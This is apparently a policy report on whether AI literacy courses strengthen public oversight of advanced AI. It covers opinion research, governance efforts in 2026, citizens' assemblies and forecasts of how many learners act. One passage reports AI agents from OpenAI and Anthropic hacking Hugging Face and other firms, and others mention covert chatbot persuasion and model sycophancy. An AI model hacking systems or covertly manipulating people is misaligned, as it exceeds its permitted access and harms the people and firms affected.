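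The results on fear make it less clear how understanding AI affects support for oversight. In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored higher on a 17-question test about AI were less afraid that it would turn against humans or make them obsolete. Five more correct answers were associated with a drop of about 0.45 points in fear on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.2 points in readiness to adopt AI. Higher scorers also rated AI as more capable.

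Better-informed people were therefore less impressed by AI and less afraid of it. Being less impressed might make them want someone to check companies' claims, while being less afraid might make them see less need for strict laws. Willingness to use AI does not show how strictly people want it regulated, because a person can use a chatbot every day and still want the government to license its maker.

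### Knowledge and support for regulation

Comparing AI experts with the public gives a rough idea of how knowledge relates to policy views. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes a study in which American voters and AI experts both favoured regulation, but voters considered risks to society as a whole more likely and more serious than experts did. Experts' support for regulation counts against the idea that people want AI regulated only because they do not understand it. But experts differ from voters in many other ways, and many earn their living from AI, so the comparison is a poor guide to how a three-hour course would change people's views.

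Surveys about AI regulation often ask mainly about feelings and beliefs. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine how trust and perceived risk relate to support for regulating AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, how predictable its consequences are, and how far they agree that it "requires regulation". Someone can answer all three questions without knowing how a model is trained or who tests it. People who agree that AI requires regulation may also want very different things, from a label on AI-generated pictures to a ban on the most powerful systems.

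*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which support for regulation tended to rise when people became aware of particular risks, such as surveillance or discrimination by automated systems. It adds that people's politics, their trust in institutions and the way a regulation is presented affect their answers.

But learning about risks is only part of understanding AI. A lesson about discrimination will probably make people want rules against discrimination, just as a lesson about faster cancer diagnosis might make them want fewer obstacles to medical AI. Both lessons could be accurate and would still push opinion in the direction their authors chose. If a government found more support for its policy after a course, it would need to rule out this effect before attributing the change to better understanding.

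Researchers can now also simulate the public, which is cheaper than surveying it. Das and colleagues created 3,200 AI agents with backgrounds taken from Canadian respondents to the OECD's skills survey, and asked them to rate 20 policies in Canada's AI strategy. When the agents rated their support for the policies, 99.5% of the ratings were in the upper half of the scale. When they rated how well the policies would improve AI literacy, only 36% were. Das and colleagues warn that the ratings do not estimate Canadian public opinion. Language models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, so their approval is not evidence that Canadians approve.

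### Persuasion by chatbots

A course has to compete with everything else that influences people's opinions, including AI itself. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared two ways of using a chatbot to change opinions about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In one, people used a chatbot for eight weeks, and it covertly argued against their view when the subject came up. In the other, people had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly.

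The covert chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about as much as campaign advertisements change how people feel about a candidate, and the true effect could have been close to zero. The open conversation moved opinions about ten times as much.

This is somewhat reassuring about hidden influence, at least on a subject that may seldom come up in everyday use, but less so about open persuasion. Someone could finish a balanced course on AI policy and then discuss the subject with a chatbot that argues for one side, and the conversation might change their opinion more than the course did.

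Such conversations can also be beneficial. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which talking with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. But a large change of opinion does not show that someone has learned anything, because a persuasive chatbot can shift opinions in either direction.

A course may therefore do more for oversight by preparing people to resist persuasion than by changing their opinions directly. For example, the short warning that Orchinik and Rand tested made people harder to persuade without significantly lowering their trust in AI. They also cite earlier research which found that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by talking to it, so a course designed to build trust could make people easier to persuade.

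### More oversight, less oversight or a different kind

The research gives no good reason to expect that understanding AI will make people in general want more or less oversight of it. Knowledge of science is weakly linked to attitudes towards it, and the link varies with the topic and with people's politics. The findings on AI knowledge point in both directions, and nearly all are correlations.

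More plausibly, understanding AI changes the kind of oversight people want. In the studies by Tully and colleagues, people who knew more about AI distinguished more sharply between tasks they would give to it and tasks they would not. They might make similar distinctions about policy, for instance by wanting strict testing for systems that control power stations and few rules for systems that recommend films. This is a guess based on how people choose tools, and researchers would have to test whether it holds for policies.

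Researchers could offer an AI course to a random half of a large group, then ask both halves about specific policies with realistic drawbacks. For example, they could ask whether participants would support independent safety tests that delayed every powerful new model by three months. They would ask again six months later.

Researchers would also need to follow the same people throughout. Suppose that before a course, 600 of 1,000 learners support compulsory safety tests. Afterwards, 150 of the supporters oppose the tests and 150 of the opponents support them. Support is still 600, so comparing only the totals would suggest that the course had no effect, even though 300 people changed their minds. The comparison group would show how many people change their minds without a course.

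If the course moved opinion by only 0.08 standard deviations, researchers would need about 2,500 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. If 30% dropped out before the final survey, they would have to start with about 3,600 in each. A national online course could easily recruit that many.

The researchers could also test how much it matters who writes a course. They could give some learners a version written by the ministry that promotes AI, and others a version of the same length written by a parliament's research staff. If the two groups learned equally well but wanted different policies afterwards, the likely cause would be the facts and arguments each author chose to include.

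## Tracing how public views reach decisions about advanced AI

A person who leaves an AI course with clear views still has to get them to somebody who can act on them. Democratic oversight relies on some ordinary citizens to report harms to a body that can investigate, and to vote against politicians who ignore warnings, but it doesn't require them to inspect a model or check its test results. How much they can achieve depends on who makes the decision. The public could take part in very different ways in four of the main efforts to control advanced AI in 2026.

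### Four decisions and how citizens can influence them

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the four. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and restrict their sale. It can fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its first big test concerns AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked the AI company Hugging Face and three other firms. The Commission's AI Office was looking into both companies by October, though lawyers disagreed about how far the law reaches (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). By early December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations within weeks (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

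Anyone in the EU can complain to a national authority that an AI system breaks the law. But for general-purpose models, the law gives a specific right to complain only to businesses that build products on them. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office, and AI companies' employees can report problems to it anonymously. Other people have to go through the European Parliament, which accepts petitions, can question commissioners, and is next elected in 2029.

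US President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with no penalty for missing the date (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

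The president's task force and the companies decide what happens under the accord, which Congress did not vote on. US agencies usually have to publish a draft regulation and invite comments, but not for a voluntary agreement. Citizens can press their members of Congress to replace the accord with a law. If a company breaks a public promise, they can also report it to the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against firms that deceive consumers. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding, which would probably give the public more chances to comment.

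Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants Congress to go further. In September he called for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. The law would also limit how fast AI could be used to build its own successors and slow the most advanced development more generally, though Amodei rejects a complete pause.

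Only Congress can turn this outline into law, so Americans can influence it by contacting their representatives, giving evidence to committees and voting. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of it voluntarily, but without a law, voters cannot make the company continue or make its competitors do the same.

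Britain's plan is the furthest from a binding decision. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would have four aims, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and quickly report incidents;
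- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept from people who would misuse it.

G20 leaders work by consensus and cannot make law, so each country would have to put the compact into effect itself. British citizens can write to their MP, send evidence to a parliamentary committee or start a petition, which Parliament considers for debate if it gets 100,000 signatures. Burnham announced the plan to a committee of MPs who can call him back to explain his progress. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. The announcement includes no plan to consult the public. Under the compact, people would be told about risks but would have no formal say in how governments responded.

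A course could teach in half an hour how people in one country can make their views on advanced AI known. This would be more useful for oversight than another half hour on how a chatbot works, as long as those views reach someone with the power to act.

### How much voters need to know

Some political scientists think voters can hold governments to account only if they know a fair amount about what those governments have done. Others think a small number of attentive people can provide most of that accountability.

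The economist Anthony Downs explained in 1957 why most people will not become well informed. Suppose a better AI law would be worth $10,000 to a voter, and one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. The expected gain from learning enough to vote correctly is a tenth of a cent, too little to justify a minute's reading. This assumes people think only of themselves. If a voter also counts the same benefit to 300 million other people, the expected gain is about $300,000. But many people who care about others still do not study policy, perhaps because they doubt their effort would matter.

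Voters' ignorance would matter less if their mistakes cancelled out. In 1996, the political scientist Larry Bartels tested whether they do, using surveys from six US presidential elections. He compared the votes of well-informed and poorly informed people of similar age, income and background to estimate how a fully informed electorate would have voted. By his estimate, sitting presidents did almost five percentage points better than they would have with that electorate. Other differences between the two groups could explain some of the gap, but the result suggests that ignorance can favour one side as well as add random error.

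Arthur Lupia studied a 1988 California vote on five complicated proposals to reform insurance, questioning voters as they left polling stations in Los Angeles. People who knew little about the proposals but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much as well-informed people did. The industry's position served as a cue, a piece of easily found information that stands in for detailed knowledge. In later work, Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argued that it makes sense to follow a cue only when the person giving it knows the subject and either shares the voter's interests or faces some penalty for lying.

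In 1984, McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz made a similar argument about legislatures, comparing two ways of supervising government agencies. In "police patrols", legislators look for problems by examining a sample of an agency's work. With "fire alarms", they give citizens and interest groups the means to spot problems and complain, and step in when somebody does. Fire alarms take less of legislators' time and may catch more of the problems that voters care about. Most citizens don't need to know anything about the agency, as long as the people it harms can recognise the harm and reach somebody who will listen.

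### Public opinion and the 2026 midterms

Americans broadly support AI regulation. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. But support has little influence on politicians if people do not vote on it, and the November 2026 congressional and state elections gave a mixed picture of how much the issue mattered:

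| Source | What voters were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, a Republican polling firm | What drove their vote | 1% said AI |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% said AI data centres |
| AP Voter Poll | The most important issue facing the country | About 40% said the economy and 30% the state of democracy |
| CBS News exit poll | Whether data centres were a factor in their vote | Over half called them a major factor |

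The first figure comes from Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026), and the second from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The others come from PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

These results are compatible, because people can name only one top issue but many major factors. A politician choosing which promise to keep will probably pay more attention to the economy, but ignoring an issue that matters to half of voters can still be dangerous.

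Voters had a clearer effect where they could decide directly. By Mills's count, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local votes on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The day after the election, Reason reported two defeats for opponents. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes.

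This fits Downs's argument fairly well. In a small town, one vote counts for more, and people can see what a data centre might do to their electricity bills or water supply. They did not need to learn how AI works to form an opinion, and teaching them may not have changed their minds. When Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, told focus groups that data centres support services such as GPS and Netflix, some participants replied that those services already worked well enough.

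The effect on higher offices is harder to judge. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Republicans were unpopular for many other reasons, and Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. The magazine suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer distinguished them.

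Groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, launched with about $100 million and supported candidates from both parties.

However, a vote against a data centre gives little guidance on how companies should test the models that run in it. Some voters were anxious about AI in general, and a data centre was something nearby they could oppose. A developer that loses a local vote can build elsewhere and release the same model. The midterm results are poor evidence of what voters think about outside evaluators or limits on AI research.

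### Whether cues and alarms work for advanced AI

In California, voters could learn a lot from the insurance industry's position because insurers mostly wanted the same thing. AI companies, by contrast, disagree in public. Amodei asks for legal limits on his own industry, while Brockman helps fund a network that seeks to push regulation in the opposite direction. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said in a Newsweek webinar that some industry leaders ask for rules but do not want them to do much.

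A voter could take Amodei's proposal as a sincere warning, since slower development might cost Anthropic money. Another could suspect that he wants rules smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Both readings are reasonable. Amodei knows the subject, but his support is a weak cue because voters cannot tell how far he shares their interests. They would do better to follow someone who understands AI and gains nothing from the outcome, if they can find one. Helping people judge who is independent may therefore be one of the most useful things a short course can do.

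The hacking of Hugging Face better supports the view that a few attentive groups are enough. The victims were technology firms, which could recognise an attack, and the Commission had the legal power to demand answers. Its inquiry did not depend on millions of Europeans understanding AI agents.

Public complaints can alert governments to a problem only after somebody notices it. A person whom an AI system turns down for a job may never learn that a machine was involved. Some experts fear that the most advanced systems could cause harms that nobody could reverse after the first complaint. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, warned in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).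 If so, governments also need inspectors who look for problems before systems are released.

Complaints also need an official who is willing and able to respond. Somebody might discover that a company had missed its deadline under the White House Accord, but the accord provides no penalty, so politicians would have to decide to act. They have more reason to do so if they expect voters to care, so the attentive few still depend to some extent on everyone else.

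### Evidence that the public cannot see

However well informed voters are, they can judge only the available evidence. METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent part of the autumn examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it access to a large amount of internal data. Most METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

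The public can read that conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers at both organisations very uncertain. Outsiders cannot check whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

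An earlier Anthropic report shows how much can depend on what the company leaves out. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

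The public statement was accurate if the estimate was right, since 1.97 is less than 2. But most readers would have taken it to mean that the speed-up was well short of double. Numeracy would not have helped them, because they did not have the estimate. In its review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section of the August report (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

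Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This concern is partly commercial, but there is also a safety argument for it, because publishing ways to accelerate AI research could make the risk worse. Requiring companies to publish everything would therefore be hard to defend.

Governments deal with similar problems in defence and intelligence by letting a few legislators or inspectors see secret material and report on it. The same arrangement could work for AI if the inspectors could demand documents and the company could not edit their conclusions. Citizens would still have to take the inspectors' word for what they saw. Although a course cannot supply the missing evidence, it can teach people to ask who has seen all of it, who chose those people and whether they may disclose what was removed.

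### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A government can also teach a few people thoroughly instead of teaching millions briefly. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lottery so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts who disagree with one another, then discuss the evidence and make recommendations. Smaller assemblies are often called juries or panels. A deliberative poll uses a similar process, but surveys participants before and after instead of asking them to agree on a text.

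| Process | People | Time | What participants thought | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two British juries on explaining AI decisions, 2019 | 36 | Five days each | Accuracy mattered more than explanation in healthcare, but not in recruitment or criminal justice | The data protection regulator drew on the results in its guidance |
| Belgian citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 | Three weekends | Made recommendations on Europe's approach to AI | Advisory only |
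| America in One Room, a deliberative poll on national politics, 2019 | More than 500 | Four days | Republican support for making unauthorised immigrants leave before applying to return fell from 79% to 40% | Not tied to a government decision |
| Oregon panel on a sentencing law, 2010 | 24 | Five days | Most opposed the law | Every voter received its statement, but the law passed |

The British juries show that ordinary people can make the kind of distinction oversight needs. Jurors wanted the most accurate system for diagnosing a stroke, even if nobody could explain its decisions. For a system that helped to choose job applicants, they gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy. Few surveys would have found this, because they seldom give people time to compare cases. There were only 36 jurors, so the result suggests what people may think after reflection but does not estimate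 national opinion.

Deliberation can also change opinions a great deal, although the immigration result was one of the largest changes in the American poll. Participants talked face to face with people they disagreed with, had balanced briefing material and could question experts from both sides. An online AI course offers little of this. But the organisers of a deliberation can influence its outcome through their choice of experts and questions, and people who agree to give up several days may differ from those who refuse.

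The main difficulty is getting anyone to act on the results. Belgium's panel first met in February 2024, two months after EU negotiators had agreed the main terms of the AI Act, so it came too late to influence them. Meta held a deliberative poll with Stanford University in 2023, in which 1,545 people in four countries discussed how chatbots should behave. Majorities in every country accepted human-like chatbots as long as users were told that they were talking to a chatbot. But Meta had chosen the subject and remained free to decide what to do with the answers.

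Ireland's assembly on abortion had much more influence because it was part of a formal process. Its 99 members met over five weekends and recommended changing the constitution. A parliamentary committee considered their proposals, the government called a referendum, and in 2018 about 66% of voters supported the change. An assembly on AI could play a similar role if a government promised in advance to answer each recommendation or put it to a vote in parliament.

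Assemblies cost a lot per participant. Climate Assembly UK, which Parliament commissioned in 2019, cost about £520,000 for 108 members, or roughly £4,800 each. Members spent around 60 hours on it, 20 times the length of Canada's three-hour AI course. At recent exchange rates, the C$13 million budget for Canada's AI literacy initiative would pay for about a dozen such assemblies. They would teach fewer than 1,500 people, while the initiative is meant to reach more than a million.

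The comparison is less one-sided if an assembly's report helps people who did not attend. Oregon's panel wrote a one-page statement of its findings, which the state sent to every household with the official voting guide. In an experiment, people who read the statement were much less likely to support the sentencing law than those who did not. The statement worked as a cue from fellow citizens who had studied the subject and were not campaigning for either side. The law still passed, perhaps because many voters never read the statement.

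### Training legislators, officials and journalists

A few thousand people who write laws, run agencies or report on both will shape most decisions about advanced AI. Stanford University has run a three-day course on AI for US congressional staff since 2022. In 2024 the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that supports journalism, set out to train 1,000 journalists in AI reporting within two years. Like mass courses, these efforts are hard to evaluate, because attendance figures do not show whether a law or an article improved. Offices that send staff are also likely to be interested in AI already.

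Better evidence comes from tax policy in Brazil, where Jonas Hjort and colleagues randomly invited mayors to a short session about research on tax reminder letters, a cheap way to get more people to pay on time. Learning about the research made a mayor's town about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Few programmes for the general public can show such a direct effect on policy. But sending letters is easy and has few opponents, whereas a legislator who learns how to regulate AI companies still has to overcome their lobbying and persuade colleagues.

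Training can be affordable even if each place costs far more than an online course. If each of Britain's 650 MPs and two of their staff took a three-day course at £1,000 a head, the total would be just under £2 million. The course would need repeating after elections and whenever the technology changed substantially. Some of the money might be better spent on permanent expert staff. The US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and members have since had to rely more on other agencies, outside experts and lobbyists.

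Relying on a small trained group is also politically risky, because AI companies could influence it more easily than they could millions of voters. The companies can afford to offer legislators free courses, send experts to their offices and hire their best staff. A parliament can reduce the risk by paying for the training itself and publishing the teaching materials, so that journalists and campaigners can see what its members have been taught.

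## Forecasting a real AI programme

A forecaster can judge an AI course by studying its plans or by finding out how similar efforts turned out. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman saw both methods used on the same project when he belonged to a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members' written estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had needed. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

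Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, retells the story to explain base-rate forecasting, which planners call reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a group of past projects, finds how widely their results varied, and estimates where the new project will fall in that range. The group has to be large enough to show a pattern and similar enough to the new project for the pattern to apply.

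Planners who skip these steps tend to promise too much. Across 25 rail projects, Flyvbjerg found that passenger numbers were on average 51% lower than forecast, and that forecasts had not improved in 30 years. He blames most of this on promoters who exaggerate the benefits to win funding, and cites interviews in which planners admitted doing so. Officials seeking money for a course that will "reach" a million people have a similar incentive to exaggerate.

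The UK government based its estimate of what AI Skills Boost could add to the economy on the programme's own plans. It assumed that training would raise each worker's output by 1%, multiplied this by 10 million workers, and arrived at more than £7.5 billion a year. It called the figure highly uncertain but did not use the results of any earlier mass course. If only one worker in eight gained anything lasting, as in the old rule for literacy courses, the same calculation would give just under £1 billion a year.

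A base rate still needs adjusting, because no new project is exactly like the old ones. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) recommends asking whether the project is more or less risky than those in the comparison group, and departing from the base rate only for robust and clear reasons. Learning about AI differs from learning to read in at least eight ways, and the evidence is much better for some of these differences than for others.

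### Where learning about AI should be easier

People who take an AI course can already read, so they avoid the hardest part of a literacy course. Aker and colleagues explain that in adults, recognising written words competes with recognising faces for the same area of the brain. Adults therefore need a great deal of practice before reading becomes automatic. Strong evidence supports this difference, which should raise the forecast substantially, though less for the quarter of Canadian adults with low basic skills.

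Many learners also use AI every day, so they can practise. In Niger, learners who could use their new skills on a mobile phone kept their advantage for two years. But someone who asks a chatbot to draft emails is practising how to use AI, and may never think about who tested it. After four weeks of chatbot help with judging information, people were no better at judging it alone. Daily use probably helps people remember how AI behaves, but there is only weak evidence that it helps them oversee AI.

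Online delivery lets a government enrol far more people for the same money, but it does not raise the share of them who learn. A forecast should therefore assume more enrolees but the same efficiency rate.

AI tutors can adapt to each learner, which no mass campaign could do. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* tested this on 375 adults who believed common myths about psychology, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. Some discussed their strongest mistaken belief with a chatbot, which responded to their reasons for holding it. Others read a textbook passage on the same belief, and a control group chatted with the chatbot about something unrelated. The chatbot weakened the belief more than the textbook did, both immediately and after ten days. After two months those two groups no longer differed, though both still held the myths less strongly than the control group.

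This was a randomised experiment, so it is fairly good evidence that a tutor speeds up learning, but it gives no reason to expect people to remember more a year later. The chatbot ran on a 2024 model and each conversation lasted only three rounds, so a newer tutor that people used for months might do better. For now, AI tutors justify a small upward adjustment to the forecast.

### Where it should be harder

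AI courses are far shorter than literacy courses. Ninety minutes is 0.75% of the 200 hours that learners had in an Indian district campaign, and about 0.3% of a typical African course. People who can already read need much less time than people learning to read, but probably not a hundred times less. In financial education, longer courses had larger effects, at least at first. The evidence that short courses teach less is reasonably strong, but nobody knows how much less a 90-minute course on AI teaches.

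Unlike the alphabet, AI also keeps changing, and this lowers the forecast most for courses that concentrate on current tools. It is easy to show that some lessons have gone out of date, but there is no reliable figure for how much of a course goes out of date in a year.

AI courses also differ from literacy classes in who benefits. A woman who learns to read can check a medicine label or a bill, so she has her own reasons to attend and practise. If she learns to judge an AI law, nearly all the benefit goes to other people. Aker and colleagues stress that adults want to use what they learn immediately, and few people have an immediate use for knowing a regulator's powers. This is a good argument for public funding, since people will not pay for such a course themselves, but it is also a reason to expect fewer of them to finish, practise or act. The economic reasoning is sound, but the evidence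 on AI courses is indirect.

Finally, some sponsors of AI courses also sell AI. Google's AI Opportunity Fund supports a scheme in which Amii, the institute that runs Canada's courses, trains 125,000 students a year, according to Amii (2025). Technology companies supply many of Britain's courses. Cole also describes Canada's training as central to the government's efforts to increase AI adoption and trust. An article in Policy Options (2026), a Canadian magazine, argued that AI teaching in schools should prioritise a critical understanding of the risks over enthusiastic adoption.

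Sponsors can also bring expertise and money that a ministry lacks, and a course they help fund may still be honest about AI's faults. The conflict of interest is well documented, but its effect on what people learn is a guess. The conflict is a stronger reason to doubt that a course will cover oversight than to doubt that it will teach anything.

### Short courses as a comparison

Literacy campaigns may not meet Flyvbjerg's requirement that past projects be truly comparable. Short courses for adults who went to school look much more like an AI course, since their learners can already read and many of them study online.

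Few organisers of such courses have measured what people learned. England's Skills Toolkit is perhaps the closest match, but its figures were unreliable, as Patel reported. Its successor, AI Skills Boost, has not yet provided the missing evidence. Enterprise Nation, a business network that has joined the programme, reported a total of 1.7 million completed courses by April 2026, up from a million in January. That total doesn't show how many people took the courses or what they can do.

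Experiments are more useful, particularly on how fast a brief lesson fades. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), some people read a short text warning them about a misleading petition on climate science, while others did an unrelated task. Both groups then saw the petition, either straight away or some time later, and estimated how far scientists agree that humans are warming the climate.

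| When people saw the petition | Advantage of those who read the warning, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Straight away | 0.74 |
| After 8 days | 0.38 |
| After 29 days | 0.28 |

A little over a third of the advantage remained after a month. In a second experiment, people played a game about how misinformation works. The immediate effect was similar, but after nine days the researchers could no longer distinguish it from chance. People who remembered more of a lesson were better protected by it, which suggests that forgetting causes much of the decline.

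These results come from paid volunteers taking part in research at a screen. Ordinary learners will be less attentive, and many will leave halfway. The written warning also covered only one narrow point, and results after a month may not hold after a year.

A forecaster can still make a rough estimate from short courses. Suppose half of the people who enrol in an AI course finish it, 15% of those who finish reach the standard for the first time, and a fifth of that group still meet it a year later. With these three assumed rates, 15,000 out of a million enrolees would reach the standard and still meet it a year later (1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.2).

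It makes sense to start from the literacy figures, because literacy campaigns provide better evidence of what happens when a government tries to teach millions of people. The short-course estimate can then serve as a check, since short courses are the better comparison for how people learn and forget.

### A forecast for one million people

The example assumes that one million Canadians enrol in the 90-minute public course. A lasting learner is someone who could not pass a test like the five questions for citizens before the course but can a year later. Under the 1970s rule for literacy courses, 12.5% of enrolees, or 125,000 people, would become lasting learners.

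Later figures give a wide range around that number. Abadzi reports a median pass rate of 56%, and says that when researchers later sampled graduates, between 12% and 60% met literacy criteria. If the 56% is a share of everyone who enrolled, the result is about 67,000 to 336,000 (1,000,000 × 0.56 × 0.12 or 0.60). If it is a share of those who finished, and 78% finish, the range falls to about 52,000 to 262,000.

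In Bangladesh, the "graduates" included people who had completed the course without learning to read. Multiplying by the pass rate would then count the same failures twice. Using the completion rate alone gives a range of 94,000 to 468,000. The old rule's estimate of 125,000 falls within all three ranges, so it is a sensible starting point.

The forecast must next be adjusted for a 90-minute course, but no formula combines the eight differences. The estimate should be higher because the learners can already read, and lower because the course has less than 1% of the teaching time, the subject keeps changing, and people have weaker personal reasons to learn it. The example assumes that the course produces a fifth as many lasting learners as a literacy course would. That may well be too high, since judging claims about advanced AI is closer to reading for understanding than to recognising words.

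Not all lasting learners will act on what they know, so the example assumes that 10% of them take at least one civic action on AI within a year, such as answering a consultation, appealing against an automated decision or writing to their MP.

| Step | Rate | People | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrol in the course | – | 1,000,000 | Assumed |
| Become lasting learners under the 1970s literacy rule | 12.5% | 125,000 | Abadzi |
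| Still do so when the course lasts 90 minutes | 20% | 25,000 | Assumed |
| Take any civic action on AI within a year | 10% | 2,500 | Assumed |

If Canada has about 28 million electors (also an assumed figure), the 25,000 lasting learners make up 0.09% of them, or about one in 1,100. The 2,500 who act make up 0.009%, or about one in 11,000.

The estimate from short courses was 15,000 lasting learners, reasonably close to 25,000. This is only mildly reassuring, because different assumptions would have changed either figure a lot.

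Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Number changed | Low value | People who act | High value | People who act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting learners under the literacy figures | 67,000 | 1,340 | 336,000 | 6,720 |
| Share of these left with a 90-minute course | 2% | 250 | 50% | 6,250 |
| Share of lasting learners who act | 2% | 500 | 20% | 5,000 |

The adjustment for the short course affects the result most. Varying it across its range changes the result 25-fold, compared with tenfold for civic action and fivefold for the literacy figures. It also has the least evidence behind it, because researchers have rarely tested what people can do a year after a short lesson on AI.

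About 27 people would act if every number were at its low value, and 33,600, or about one elector in 830, if every number were at its high value. The number of people is therefore very uncertain, but it is fairly certain to be a tiny share of the electorate. Even if all 28 million electors took the course and learned at the central rate, only 70,000 would act, or one in 400.

A small number of people can still be useful. The 2,500 would average about seven in each of Canada's 343 federal constituencies, and seven well-argued letters might persuade an MP to ask a minister a question. But some of them would have written anyway. In Senegal, even two years of literacy classes were associated with a rise of only 12 percentage points in women's likelihood of having contacted an official, and in Mali a civics course did not raise participation on average.

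To be fairly sure of keeping a promise about the number of informed citizens, a ministry should promise less than the central forecast and choose a number nearer to the low values in the table. Flyvbjerg similarly adjusts cost estimates according to how much risk an investor will accept. For a British rail project, he would add 40% to the estimate if investors accept an even chance of going over budget, and 68% if they want that chance to be only one in ten.

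### Three other ways to spend the money

If Canada spent the entire C$13 million budget of its AI literacy initiative on the 90-minute course, it would pay C$13 for each of the million enrolees. Spending the money on a different design might do more for oversight.

**A longer course with practice and yearly updates.** Learners would spend 20 hours over ten weeks working through realistic cases, then answer practice questions every month and take a one-hour update each year. Few people will give up that much time, so the example assumes that only 250,000 enrol, at C$52 each. It also assumes that 12.5% of them, or 31,250 people, become lasting learners, the same rate as under the old literacy rule. If 10% of those lasting learners act, that is 3,125 people.

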